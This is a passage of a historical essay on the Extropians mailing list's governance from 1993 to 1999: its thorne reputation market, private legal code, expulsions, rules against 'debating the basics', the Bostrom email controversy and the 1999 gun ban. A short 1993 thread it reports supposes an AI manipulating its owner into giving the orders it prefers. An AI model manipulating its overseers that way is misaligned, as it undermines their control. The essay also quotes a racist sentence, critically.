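Finney had explained the weakness in a message on the evening of 26 July. Share prices would match reputations only as long as traders believed they did and traded accordingly, because nothing outside the market tied the two together. If prices drifted, traders would start following the prices instead of the reputations, and the prices would drift further. He considered the objection that ordinary money also depends only on belief, and replied that a mortgage lender must give up its claim to a house once the borrower has paid enough dollars, whether or not the lender still wants dollars. Thornes had no such support, so he expected the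 market to collapse.

In his September message to the Cypherpunks about the list software, Cromwell described a plan that would have met this objection. Every subscriber would get an account in electronic money in return for the yearly fee. Posting would cost digital postage, and members could trade the money on HEx or anywhere else. Since ExI would have to accept it as payment for running the list, the money would have what Cromwell called "a real backing". He also considered using the cryptographer David Chaum's form of digital cash, so that the administrators couldn't see who was paying whom.

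HEx closed in 1994, and Moneyness takes this as proof that Finney was right. But traffic on the list collapsed that same year, so a market that depended on its members might have closed even if he was wrong. Until then, thornes had some value in practice. People sold old books and copies of papers on digital cash for them, and Szabo offered a newsletter about overpriced reputations at 100 thornes an issue.

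The market did not help readers judge a warning. As of late July 1993, the most recent sale of a share in AI had been for 0.20 thornes. This could have meant that traders thought AI was far away, that they found it boring, or that nobody else had tried to sell shares. Unlike in Hanson's Idea Futures, no future event would settle what a share was worth, so the price contained no information about whether AI was dangerous.

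### Dangers discussed in the same weeks

May complained that debates about the list's own systems took up much of its traffic. The digest of 17 July has seven messages about the new exchange rules and three in a thread Hanson had started that day on the biggest problems that future technologies might cause. Hanson argued that members' shared expectations about AI, nanotechnology and similar subjects gave them an advantage in predicting the consequences, and that a few big dangers could outweigh many benefits. His examples included grey goo, "insolent AI", weapons that would destabilise the world, and the torture of copied minds. He added that he was more interested in hearing what people worried about than what they didn't consider a problem.

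Hanson's request was probably more useful than the legal code to someone with a warning. It discouraged members from dismissing each worry as soon as somebody raised it, while the code protected people from insults. People were still answering him ten days later, when Peter McCluskey wrote that AI might harm the human race through indifference.

Edgar Swank replied to McCluskey's message on 31 July under the heading "AI's as dangerous slaves". He agreed that it would be dangerous to give a robot the goal of making its owner happy. He preferred one that was compelled to follow orders, because its owner could at least countermand a bad order before the damage was done. He saw that a clever machine might manipulate its owner into giving the orders it preferred, and suggested asking it whether it had done so. This relies on the machine answering honestly, which Swank thought it might do because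 it would have no real interests of its own. He conceded that an uploaded human mind would have such interests and would be under no compulsion to tell the truth.

Other members disliked the tone of these discussions. In another digest of 27 July, Paul Whitmore asked whether anyone else had noticed a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in the messages about competition with robots. On 8 August, Szabo wrote that he had heard two calls from environmentalists to halt or severely regulate nanotechnology because of the "much-hyped" grey goo problem. He called this "Leading-edge Luddism" and argued that grey goo would require technology far beyond anything that existed. Although he gave a reason, "Luddite", the old name for workers who smashed machines, was a damaging word on a list devoted to technological progress. It would have been hard to bring charges over it, because Whitmore aimed it at a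 strain of anxiety and Szabo at people who weren't subscribers.

### The removal of James Donald

The administrators went beyond suspension with James Donald. He had been arguing with Metzger since at least July 1993, when Donald complained that K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had misrepresented his criticisms and called him an ignorant bluffer. Metzger answered that Drexler was "100% on target" and that Donald showed no signs of understanding the subject.

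Donald said he was expelled for his insults over the quantum computer bet, but Cromwell said the cause was the message forged in Metzger's name. Because the list charged for use, a forged message took credits from Metzger's account. It also distorted the list's statistics and could use up his posting quota for the day. May had seen the forged message and was surprised by it, but he couldn't say who had sent it.

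Even if Cromwell was right about the reason, the removal didn't follow the code as he described it, which provided for warnings and a suspension of up to three days. He explained that the Institute had given Harry S. Hawk (another name Shapiro used) full autonomy in managing the list. The administrator therefore had the final say over whether a member stayed, as the owner of any ordinary list would.

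Donald returned to the subject in November 1994, when the Cypherpunks were arguing about whether Eric Hughes, who managed their list, could require people to sign their messages cryptographically. May quotes him in *Re: We are ALL guests (except Eric)* (1994). Donald argued that Hughes owned the list and could change its rules for any reason or none. He thought the Extropians' case was different because they had claimed to run their list according to principles of justice, and this "questionable and grandiose claim" had caused the debate over who owned it. May replied that he had never mentioned justice, and that a rule could be unwise even if the owner had every right to make it.

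Donald had a grudge, but Newstrom, who apparently had none, made nearly the same complaint about the welcome message. Because ExI had promised private law, a member who disliked a decision could call it a breach of the list's own principles, and that argument could go on for weeks. If ExI had simply said that it owned the list and would remove people who caused trouble, he could only have called the decision foolish.

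### Why the list went quiet

May believed that the legal code had caused more trouble than it prevented. He blamed it for dozens of flames, because it encouraged people to file charges and countercharges, and everyone then argued about the charges, the warnings and the system itself. He wrote that a formal code invites "law hacking" by people with an axe to grind, who will find the gaps in any code that tries to cover every possibility. He preferred the Cypherpunks' approach of few or no rules, under which "somehow the turkeys end up leaving".

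Cromwell replied that all of this was true. He said the legal system had gone through a "shakeout", with huge debates about its fairness and objectivity, but things had settled down since the list became commercial and "the big players" left. The Cypherpunks' turkeys, he said, generated a lot of heat before they departed, which some people found irritating. He and May agreed about what had happened during the shakeout but disagreed about whether it had been worth it. Cromwell didn't credit the code with the calm, and the two changes he mentioned would have reduced the traffic under any code.

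A third poster, who signed as "nathan", suggested in another *Re: Extropian Justice* message that the fee may have done as much as the clever software. He offered to run a mailing list that cost $10,000 a year and predicted that it would have very few debates about the fairness of the system. He added that he would think twice about paying even two cents to give his opinion.

Judging by the numbers, he had a point. Traffic had already dropped from its peak to about 50 messages a day by January 1994, when May left. He later wrote that he and Metzger had gone "for our own reasons". Wilson, who forwarded the count of 24 messages to the Cypherpunks in June, joked to May that the list had certainly quieted down since his departure. The software divided the total by seven to get an average of three a day, but the dates on the report run from 23 May to 3 June. If they are right, the period was twelve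 days, which would make the average two. Nobody posted more than two messages in that time.

The loss of May and Metzger alone could hardly explain such a large drop, even counting the replies from people who argued with them. The rest of the handful must have left or gone quiet too, and a charge for posting would have given them a reason. With two or three messages a day, members had very little to sue each other about, and Cromwell reported that they rarely used the legal system any more.

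May recalled that the filters used a fair amount of processor time, and that ExI introduced the subscription fee partly to pay for this. He thought the fee had apparently driven membership much lower. *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) confirms that for a significant period only ExI members and other paying subscribers could use the list. According to the same post, the fee ended when the list moved to a new server and off-the-shelf software, a little over three years before August 1998. The paid period therefore began after September 1993 and ended around the first half of 1995.

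After he left, May knew about the list only from what friends told him. By January 1997, a year after he repeated the rumour of less than one message a day, he had heard that traffic was back to about 40 messages a day and that the fee was gone. The newer figure is close to the average in the public archive that began in 1996. By then he wanted others to learn from the list's experiments, so he urged Cypherpunks proposing similar schemes to look for the old Extropians archives and suggested that somebody still on the list write a long article about the results.

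Some members later remembered these years as a golden age. When Anders Sandberg, another subscriber, suggested in June 1999 that they stop mourning it and think about the next one, Bell agreed and warned against "ancestor worship". He wrote that the old list had suffered from many of the same problems as the current one, and that ignorant flaming was even more annoying when bandwidth was scarce. He doubted that it had attracted bigger names. Many of the people members now missed had not been well known at the time, and many others had never become famous. He wasn't advising the list to ignore its problems, and he noted that ExI had acted before by setting up what he called "a list governance process". Bell had written the essay on competing private law, but he didn't mention competing bodies here.

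## The open list and the limits written into its rules, 1995–1998

In mid-1995 ExI stopped charging for the Extropians list and replaced the software that Cromwell and Shapiro had developed with Majordomo, a standard mailing list program. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Institute, looked back on the change three years later in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*. He recalled that most people who wrote to the early list had known each other outside it, but many who joined after the change had never met the founders or one another.

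Strangers who quarrel by email have only the text, while friends can phone each other and can usually tell when the other person is joking. Newstrom had already found that members didn't want to live under a protection body run by a stranger, and much of the list now consisted of strangers. Majordomo had no equivalent of the "::exclude" command, so anyone who wanted to block a person or a thread had to set up a filter in their own mail program.

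Anyone could join the list for free from mid-1995, but outsiders couldn't browse its messages until the web archive started in the summer of 1996. This is probably why More wrote in August 1996, a year after the fee ended, that the list had always been private until then.

### The welcome message

New subscribers received a long introduction signed by McFadzean, the list's manager, and More, the Institute's president. McFadzean posted a copy on 4 October 1996 at the request of Hara Ra, a member who had lost his own in a computer crash. "We do not like rules for their own sake", the two men wrote, explaining that they had included only the rules needed to keep discussion "high and polite". Staying subscribed counted as agreeing to them.

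Several of the rules saved readers' time. Newcomers were supposed to read the list for a while before posting, and nobody was supposed to send messages that only said "me too". Members could put a prefix such as PHIL:, MATH: or CHAT: in the subject line so that readers could delete a message without opening it. Posts about the list itself were supposed to carry the prefix META:, so anyone who shared May's boredom with debates about the list's own systems could filter them out.

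The rules on quarrels were much stricter: "fighting and insulting are not allowed!" A member who was really annoyed by someone could ignore it, reply off the list, or make a formal complaint. The message numbers these options 1, 2 and 5. Options 3 and 4 may have been commands in the old software, but that is a guess. The private legal code survived in name, with the list administrator as judge and a separate adjudicator for appeals.

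The target of a flame was not allowed to reply in public. McFadzean and More listed the usual excuses for doing so: upholding one's honour, setting the record straight, or announcing that one would no longer read the offender's posts. Their answer was "DON'T!" They considered such replies flames "in their own right", and even an angry tone could break the rule. Anyone who replied publicly was taking the law into their own hands and risked censure or removal.

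The ban on public replies made sense because a flame war can't start until somebody answers. It protected bystanders, whom a private settlement would have left out.

The ban could also keep a member from publicly correcting a misquotation. If someone misquoted his argument and mocked him in the same sentence, a public reply might count as a second flame. He could complain or write privately instead, but then the correction would reach only one or two of the several hundred people who had read the misquotation. A calm public reply about the argument alone was presumably safe, though the administrator had to judge whether it was calm.

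Governments also send everyone to a single court and forbid them to enforce their own rights. Privately produced law was supposed to make this unnecessary. The 1996 rules kept the vocabulary of privately produced law but left the administrator with no competitors. They include censure and removal as penalties, but not the suspensions of 24 to 72 hours that Cromwell had described two years earlier.

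Members forgot the rules or never read them, and in April 1997 Mike C. reposted them as a reminder. His copy still included the invitation to complain "to me", but he had taken that wording from the welcome message, so he may not have had any official role.

### "Debating the basics"

The rules also limited what members should argue about. McFadzean and More described the list as a place to exchange new information and techniques, "and not as a forum for debating the basics". Members often had lively disagreements, but rarely about basic issues. The rules gave two examples of what to avoid, arguing for socialized medicine and arguing for dying a natural death at sixty. Judging by experience, other members would refute such arguments and eventually ignore them.

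This rule had no penalty. It was a forecast that other readers would lose interest, and it depended on them to do so. That suited believers in spontaneous order better than the rules on fighting did. It was also less visible than a ban. Someone expelled by the administrator would know it and could appeal, but someone everybody ignored might never find out whether he had raised a forbidden topic or just written a dull message.

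The same welcome message included Hal Finney's reasons for the limit. He wrote that immortality and a world without governments seem absurd to people who haven't read the books behind them, and that nobody can make a convincing case for immortality in a page or two. He therefore thought newcomers should read first. The reading list included Drexler on nanotechnology, Moravec on robots, Friedman on private law and Richard Dawkins on evolution. After reading, newcomers might still doubt that the ideas were practical, but they could discuss them with others on common ground.

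Finney welcomed that sort of doubt. Extropians were not dogmatists, he wrote, and if practical problems stood in the way of their hopes, "we should be discussing them now, so that solutions can be found". He was less welcoming to people who found the ideas immoral. Anyone who didn't agree that people should try to break through all the limits on them "probably won't benefit from discussion with Extropians". The list was not meant to win converts, he wrote, because most people instinctively found the ideas either attractive or abhorrent. Arguing there that governments are good for us or that death is desirable wasted everyone's time and led to serious flaming.

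On this view, a member could say that cryonics would fail because freezing destroys too much of the brain. This is an objection to the means, and somebody might fix the problem. A member who said that people ought to die to make room for their children was objecting to the aim, whether or not freezing could be made to work.

This was a sensible way to save time on an open list. New people joined constantly, and members who wanted to discuss how to preserve a brain would otherwise have had to keep explaining why anyone would want to. Finney claimed only that the moral critics would gain little, not that they were wrong. The drawback was that the list was a poor place to find out whether the group's aims were mistaken.

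The distinction was harder to apply to politics. Someone might want everyone to live for centuries and believe that a public health service would achieve this sooner. By Finney's test this looks like a practical disagreement about means, but the welcome message used socialized medicine as its first example of a basic issue. Finney too put the claim that governments are good for us next to the claim that death is desirable. Both texts treated opposition to government as one of the aims, although a person could easily share the hopes about technology without opposing government.

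Friedman's doubts about copyright under private law concerned a practical problem with a shared ideal, and members took them seriously. Another writer could have argued from the same premises, and no less soundly, that a state should provide copyright, but that would have counted as debating the basics. A warning about a dangerous technology could likewise be on or off topic depending on the remedy proposed with it.

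Within these limits, members were hard on each other's ideas. In December 1996 Hanson's *Go "Old Farts" Go!* praised the recent scepticism on the list, where someone would post an enthusiastic but not very rigorous analysis of some future change and others would point out the holes. He was replying to Finney, who had wondered whether the Extropian Principles should say something about critical thinking, because optimistic people can get "sucked into some seductive but misleading ideas". More's 1998 revision of the Principles included one called Rational Thinking.

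### An argument about giving offence

Neither the ban on insults nor the rule about basics covered how bluntly members should state an unpopular idea. They argued about this in August 1996, after More had encouraged subscribers to join a discussion on HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine. David Musick, a list member, upset readers there by telling them that they could keep their limitations if they wished, but "ultimately, they will cost you your existence". Douglas Houts thought this sounded like a threat and would drive away people who might have changed their minds. More agreed that it would put up mental barriers, and noted that somebody on HotWired had again accused the Extropians of being a cult.

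Musick admitted the next day that he had done it on purpose, to get people excited enough to state their real concerns, which he would then answer in a few very nice posts. In *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) then explained what he meant by offence. He opposed insulting people or ridiculing their beliefs, because this closes their minds. But he thought presenting a strange idea with "no sugar coating" could provoke people into thinking about it, and he would rather people questioned what he said than believed it.

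Sarah Marr answered that giving offence was either unnecessary or counterproductive. She argued that people who could treat a blunt statement as an intellectual challenge would also listen to a polite argument, while everyone else would react emotionally and stop listening. She allowed that bluntness might help a small third group, but expected the damage to outweigh the gain. She suggested telling people just enough to make them curious, then answering the questions they had begun to ask themselves.

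Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined in with *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996). He wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that the more counterintuitive and repugnant a formulation was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was logically correct. His example was a racist sentence, that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He explained that, based on what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and added that he might be wrong about the facts.

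Bostrom denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly, but he had begun to see that most listeners would hear hatred in the sentence. He illustrated this with a second sentence that contained a racial slur. He cautioned Musick that although he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, it might work less well on people "out there". He thought it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", though whoever did so might suffer some personal damage.

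The replies began within hours, though the archive dates two of them a day before the post they answer, so at least one clock was wrong. Marr quoted the post in pieces and disputed its claim to objectivity. She argued that being objective depends on how people communicate as well as what they communicate, and that "stupid" is so emotive that it was naive to expect anyone to take the sentence as a neutral report. She also thought Bostrom had underestimated the harm, because Musick's behaviour on HotWired could damage Extropianism as a whole and not only Musick. Fred Moulton objected to using the claim about race as an example of a "truth". He suggested that people who wanted to practise stating offensive truths should choose ones about themselves.

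Bostrom kept defending his wording. In a message that Marr quoted on 25 August, he agreed that "stupid" was emotive but suggested that the connotation might wear off if people used the word as though it had none. Marr pointed out that gay people had reclaimed "queer" by applying it to themselves, which is very different from having others apply it to them. Another member, Sunah Cherwin, had told Bostrom he could pick precisely the word he wanted. Bostrom replied on 26 August that emotionally loaded words often replace arguments in public debate. He found such words more expressive than any others he had and thought dropping them would "pay a tribute to that practice".

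By 30 August Bostrom was asking whether his critics had taken the sentence to be about all Black people. Eric Watt Forste answered that this was the point at issue, and that anyone who insisted on speaking in ways he knew people would misunderstand would run into trouble. If Bostrom wanted to free statements about the statistics of human psychology from their emotional associations, he would have to speak very carefully at all times, and Forste doubted that this was worthwhile.

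Forste's objection undermines the defence even for a reader who cares only about accuracy. Bostrom's explanation concerned an average score on a test, but the sentence he liked mentions neither an average nor a test, so the dry version would have been more exact as well as less insulting. He also gave no reference for the claim, though people on the list challenged each other to put up thousands of dollars over unsupported statistics. Marr and Forste mostly discussed how listeners would take the sentence, and Moulton came closest to asking whether it was true.

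These critics all relied on argument, and none asked McFadzean to act. The complaint procedure was designed for fights between subscribers, but this sentence insulted millions of people without naming a subscriber. The list's leaders had considered a statement against racism earlier that month. Burch worried that opponents and a superficial press might associate Extropians with racism and the militia movement. More replied that racism should be "so obviously ludicrous" to people who wanted individuals to control their own biology that it wasn't an issue. He doubted that the Principles should mention it, because they set out what Extropians were for. Burch agreed and said he had been thinking more of essays for their magazine and other material.

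### What happened to the post in 2023

The web archive was only weeks old when Bostrom wrote his post, and the post stayed there. He later became a professor at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to study threats to human survival, including AI. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) reports that Émile P. Torres found the old message. Torres is a critic and former supporter of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom learned that the message was about to be published and published it himself.

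In a statement on 9 January 2023, *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom completely repudiated the "disgusting email" and called its use of a racial slur repulsive. He wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to disparities in cognitive capacity. He said that he had no expertise in whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, and left that question to others. He did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, he said, but did support giving parents wide choice about genetic screening.

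Bostrom also said he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996. The apology doesn't appear in the exchanges with Marr, Cherwin and Forste, where he was still defending the word "stupid" two days later and the sentence about race a week later. He may have apologised in private or in another post, and he may have regretted the slur while standing by the rest. He described the list as "not moderated". Nobody approved messages before they went out, but the list had a judge, a way to appeal and a rule against insults, so the noise he remembered continued despite some effort to control it.

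The apology started a second argument. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* and Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* brought the story to a wide audience, and Vice connected it with existing criticism of longtermism as eugenicist. On the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, *Does EA understand how to apologize for things* pointed out that the 1996 message had not mentioned genetics or eugenics, and that by bringing them up in his apology, Bostrom had filled that forum and others with debates about race science.

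Habiba Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, found debating race and IQ exceptionally hard emotionally and did not plan to join any long debate in the comments. Musick had not considered this drawback of bluntness. He expected offended people to answer back, but those with the most reason to object may decide that answering is not worth the distress, and the people who remain can then mistake their silence for agreement.

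An Oxford University spokesperson condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", Cherwell reported in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. The Faculty of Philosophy said it did not moderate its members' opinions, but it rejected both the views and the language. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a student, told the paper that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

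The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and Ough reports that it barred him from contacting colleagues. In the outcome of 10 August 2023, which Bostrom added to his apology, the investigators wrote that they did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views. They accepted the apology as sincere, and he returned to his duties.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email surfaced. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked whether the email played any part in the closure and that the university had said no. Oxford has not contradicted this. One former staff member, however, thought that the email and the argument over the apology had further damaged the institute's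 reputation.

The old privacy policy had tried to prevent this kind of trouble. The new archive evidently did not make Bostrom cautious when he wrote his post at 23, but it eventually brought the post to his employer's attention.

### The principles of 1998

Members continued to disagree about who was responsible when a blunt remark gave offence. In January 1997 Lee Daniel Crocker wrote, in a message quoted by another subscriber, that "tolerance is the obligation of listeners, not speakers". He thought rational minds could not be offended, and that taking offence meant judging an idea by emotion instead of reason. He accepted that people who speak freely will sometimes be "vocally, spectacularly, wrong", and gave one of his own old opinions as an example. Finney answered more mildly that years of arguing online had given him a thicker skin. He said he tried to address the points he could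 deal with objectively and ignore the name-calling, though this wasn't always easy.

On 22 August 1998, Burch announced ExI's new statement of principles and procedures, which made posters responsible for keeping discussion civil. Every new subscriber would receive it automatically. ExI welcomed good-natured humour but not "personalistic sarcasm, taunts and insults", and it strictly prohibited flame wars. The penalty for breaking the rules was expulsion. ExI described itself as the list's owner and could remove anyone at any time without notice, though as a courtesy it would try to follow a procedure first.

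Any subscriber or any two of ExI's directors could start a complaint. ExI would act only if the complaint identified the offending message and certified that the complainant had tried in good faith to settle the matter off the list. It would first try to resolve the dispute by private email, then either expel the accused or tell the complainant that it would take no action.

The losing side could appeal. ExI would try to assemble a panel of volunteer members who were not officers or directors, and the panel's decision would be final. But ExI chose the panel and might be unable to form one. It also warned that its staff were volunteers, that it could not guarantee it would follow the procedure, and that subscribers had no right to insist on it.

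ExI was much more candid about who held power in the 1998 document than it had been with the private courts. Donald and Newstrom had both complained that ExI promised a system of justice and then acted as an owner. Nobody could make that complaint about the 1998 document, because ExI promised almost nothing in it. The document also dealt with some of May's objections. It had few detailed rules to exploit, and the process took place off the list, so charges and countercharges no longer had to fill everybody's mailbox. Requiring a good-faith attempt at a settlement probably discouraged people from complaining just to score a point, but it also meant that a target of abuse had to write to the abuser before ExI would help.

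The old code had allowed warnings and short suspensions, but the only formal penalty under the new procedure was expulsion. This would have made ordinary rudeness hard to punish, since few administrators want to expel a regular contributor over one sarcastic message. They could still warn someone informally while trying to settle the dispute, though the text didn't provide for this. A director could also help bring a complaint that ExI would then decide, and the only check on this was the panel that ExI selected.

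The 1998 document had no rule against debating the basics. It described the list's subject as "topics of interest to transhumanists", which was broader than the Extropian Principles and did not require anyone to oppose socialized medicine. But ExI reserved the right to set the standards of discussion. The complaint procedure covered only the conduct of individual subscribers, so members had no way to appeal if the owners decided that a whole subject caused too much trouble.

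## The ban on discussing guns, June 1999

In June 1999, less than ten months after ExI published the 1998 principles, its officers suspended discussion of guns for two weeks because they decided the subject was causing too much trouble. Most of the arguments about the ban took place on the list itself, so readers of the archive can follow the dispute almost hour by hour, but not its outcome.

### How the gun threads grew

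By 27 May, five weeks after the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, a thread about property rights had turned to guns. In a message that Joe Dees quoted that day, Steve Tucker complained about insinuations and "outright name-calling". He thought everyone could agree on wanting less violence, in schools and elsewhere, and proposed testing whether the list could debate the subject rationally.

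Dees wanted to keep guns away from children, violent criminals and people with serious mental illness. His most persistent opponent was Michael Lorrey. Others joined in, including Lee Daniel Crocker, who called gun control laws "a miserable failure by any measure". By the evening of 27 May, Dees had replied, accusing him of "an Orwellian inversion".

Dees could argue well. In the first week of June, Dees (1999) asked why anyone should trust people with guns if they could not be trusted to decide who was unfit to have one. The member who replied thanked him for an interesting question, although Dees had addressed it to the "pro-gun-availability-to-kids/certifiably-insane/violent-criminal camp", a name that nobody on the other side would have accepted.

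Lorrey and Dees kept arguing because they habitually quoted and answered every message. On 7 June Lorrey told Dees that some figures were accident rates, not crime rates, and told him to get his facts straight. The next evening, Dees sent the list a reply with five earlier messages nested inside it, alternately Lorrey's and his own. They had written all six in about 25 hours, and every subscriber received each one.

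Subject lines did not prevent arguments about guns either. On 4 June Mark Phillips posted under the heading "META: Not another flamewar", adding in parentheses that there was "a bit of GUNS". Although the "META" prefix was for messages about the list itself, he gave a qualified defence of laws that let competent adults carry handguns, citing a study by the economist John Lott. Three days later, Lorrey and Dees were arguing under the same heading about whether the National Rifle Association could block a constitutional amendment.

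Part of the debate was about dangerous technology in general. A member named Dwayne asked whether people shouldn't work on ways to control themselves "before throwing heavy weapons about". He expected such technologies to reach the public before long, and said he was "profoundly pessimistic" about the future of the human race. Someone politely replied on 3 June that comments like his might show why the gun debate divided people so deeply, since Extropians were by and large optimistic about mankind's future. Temperament may well have explained the disagreement, but the reply left open Dwayne's question of whether self-control could keep up with weapons.

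### Yudkowsky's first proposal

On 28 May Eugene Leitl, a regular on this and other transhumanist lists, asked whether anybody was still listening. Yudkowsky said no, he had been deleting everything. He proposed banning two topics, guns and politics, "except for brief announcements of bad laws", though his own signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". He wrote that Extropianism was about "ultratechnology, whether the Principles say so or not", just as science fiction was about advanced technology. He wanted the list to crack down on anything that wasn't about technology at all.

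A ban on politics would have affected much more than the gun threads. The Principles of 1998 had a section on the open society, and members had been arguing about private law since the list began. The exception would have let members announce that a law was bad, but not argue that a new one was needed. Read literally, the proposal would have allowed a member to warn that a machine was dangerous, but not to suggest that a government should restrict it. Yudkowsky was complaining about guns and probably hadn't thought about this case.

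### Burch's rule

On the night of 9 June, More told the list that Greg Burch, who was more active there than he was, would announce a ruling. More said he fully supported Burch's judgment and that Burch could suspend anyone who ignored the ruling.

Yudkowsky welcomed this within two hours and asked Burch to explain his reasons in general terms, so that ExI could quickly reuse the rule on another subject. He wanted "a framework, and not a temporary exigency". He argued that as transhumanist ideas became better known, more of the people joining the list would be unfamiliar with the basics. He was happy to explain things to novices but not to argue the basics with them, and he wanted an enforced limit on "non-novel argument about the fundamentals".

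This added a penalty to the old welcome message's advice against debating the basics. Enforcing the limit would have required somebody to decide which beliefs were fundamental and whether an argument was new.

Dees saw the difficulty 26 minutes later. He wrote that he trusted the "allegedly inviolable right" of violent criminals, children and the insane to own guns was not a basic tenet of Extropianism, and added, "If it is, count me out." He was restating his side of the gun debate while discussing how to end it, but he had reason to worry. The old rules had treated opposition to government as one of the basics, and a moderator who still thought so could have silenced Dees as a novice while letting Lorrey continue.

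Burch's announcement, later on 10 June, avoided this problem by giving no opinion on what Extropians should believe. He cited the "extreme number of postings" by a few people on one topic. Guns would be off topic for two weeks from 12:01 am PST on Saturday 12 June. Anyone who started or continued a gun thread, or raised the subject in another thread, would lose their subscription for three months.

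The rule applied equally to both sides. It was also temporary, so nobody could say that ExI had declared guns unfit for Extropians to discuss. The penalty was severe. Someone who mentioned guns on the first day would have been off the list until September, about eleven weeks after everyone else could discuss them again. The private courts of the early 1990s had suspended people for at most three days.

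### Newstrom's notices

Most members observed the moratorium, but on Monday 14 June five mentioned guns within about three and a half hours. Late the next evening, Harvey Newstrom replied publicly to each of them, and to a sixth who had posted on Saturday 12 June, all within 13 minutes. Each reply quoted More's note, Burch's rule and the offending words. Each ended with the same message, which said that Newstrom was sorry to see the person violate the ban, would miss their interesting posts for three months, and hoped they would resubscribe in September. He sent a seventh reply on 16 June.

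Some cases were easy to judge. Newstrom quoted Lorrey comparing the stopping power of different pistol calibres. Phillips discussed when the law could deny guns to violent criminals. He also clearly invited Dees and Lorrey, by name, to resume the argument, saying he always looked forward to their postings on "the gun stuff".

Other cases were much less clear. CountZero joked that he couldn't hit barns with a .45 and asked whether the weapon shops of science fiction had a certain gun in stock yet. Newstrom sent him the same notice he had sent Lorrey. R. Equalizer McCall got one for writing, in a thread about Britain, that people there treat anyone seen with a gun as a dangerous criminal.

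A member posting as den Otter had suggested a "gun-cam", which he said would be easy to make with existing technology. The subject line had an asterisk in place of the vowel in "gun", which Newstrom (1999) called a "nice touch" for getting round the ban. Dees posted only one line in the thread, "Try selling them to the criminals." He was continuing the old quarrel, but den Otter had proposed an invention, and the list was meant for discussing inventions. Yudkowsky's distinction between technology and everything else would not have settled whether den Otter's post was acceptable.

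The earliest post came from Raymond Van De Walker, who wrote in a thread on high-tech weaponry that he wanted a gun that shot "ethical flechettes". Newstrom's copy shows that Van De Walker sent it at 12:46 am Pacific daylight time on 12 June. If Burch meant the ban to start at 12:01 am on Californian clocks, Van De Walker broke it by 45 minutes. But Burch had written PST, standard time, which is an hour behind daylight time. Taken literally, the ban began at 1:01 am in California, 15 minutes after Van De Walker's post.

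The rule could have been applied to Newstrom himself, since it covered anyone "raising the subject of 'guns' in existing threads" and made no exception for people reporting violations. He had now raised the subject seven times. His signature listed "Legal Hacker" among his occupations. He had once demanded a protection body of his own only to make a point, and he may have been doing something similar here. He may also have wanted ExI to do what it had said it would. His polite, identical notices are consistent with either motive.

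### More's answer to the objections

On 16 June, in *Thank you*, ExI's president, More (1999), thanked the great majority who had kept to the moratorium on guns, which he called "the g-issue". He thought a few people were overreacting to a temporary measure on a subject that "continually degenerates" and put people off the list. He admitted that the response was imperfect and was sorry that it would anger some people, but he said that doing nothing would also anger many people and that ExI would not back down.

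More had a point about the people who objected to inaction. Members who dislike a ban can complain to the whole list, while members who are tired of gun threads may just unsubscribe without telling anyone. An owner who only counted complaints would therefore underestimate the harm of leaving the list alone. A thread from the same week was called "Dwindling List Membership". More's point justified doing something, though not necessarily a topic ban with a three-month penalty.

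He also narrowed the rule. Burch had threatened any poster who raised the subject, but More wrote that only those who had "clearly and deliberately" ignored the moratorium would be removed from the list. Burch had told him that enforcement was harder than it seemed, and some of the accused had appealed. More had not yet read the appeals and promised to talk to Burch by the weekend. Under the new standard, Phillips was in a much worse position than CountZero, but someone now had to judge what each person had known and intended.

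### Property and due process

On 17 June Burch told the list that he was trying to meet a deadline in a paid case at his law practice while reviewing his own records, private emails from members, and two "indictments" by Jeff Davis and Newstrom. Calling himself "the court", he thanked them for their assistance.

Yudkowsky thought Burch was taking moderation too seriously. He said the list would be better off with immediate expulsions, with "no extended judgement and little justification". Everyone knew what an offending post was, he wrote, so Burch should "warn, then expel". He added that Burch's decisions could be reversed and that even a bad mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

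Newstrom's notices two days earlier had already disproved the claim that everyone recognised an offending post. Yudkowsky's argument about the stakes was stronger. A court takes great care before sending someone to prison because it can't give back the years, but a wrongly suspended subscriber could still read the web archive and be back in September, or sooner if Burch changed his mind. Yudkowsky's proposal also included a warning, which would have dealt with most of the marginal cases, because someone like CountZero could have dropped the joke and stayed. Burch's rule went straight to the three-month penalty, which was one reason he had to apply it so carefully.

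Newstrom denied preparing any indictment. He said he had only posted messages to the list, and he didn't see why ExI needed anybody's help to find out who had posted what. He objected that Burch was expanding "the simple process of moderating the mailing list" into a "full-blown court drama".

Burch replied on the morning of Friday 18 June. He apologised for "indictment", a word from his working life, but defended the comparison. He argued that Newstrom and Davis had acted in the spirit of private law enforcement. Under English common law, private people could prosecute crimes, and the custom lasted in parts of the United States into the twentieth century. He thought private lawsuits over injuries did a similar job for people who now opposed an overly powerful state, and said he had come to value them more as he became more libertarian.

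The comparison fits the notices fairly well, since Newstrom had gathered the evidence and named the accused without any official position. But a private prosecutor brings his case to a court he doesn't control, and here the person judging the case had also written the rule and worked for the forum's owner. Newstrom also didn't want to be a prosecutor. He had described the matter as simple moderation, in which the owner reads the posts and acts.

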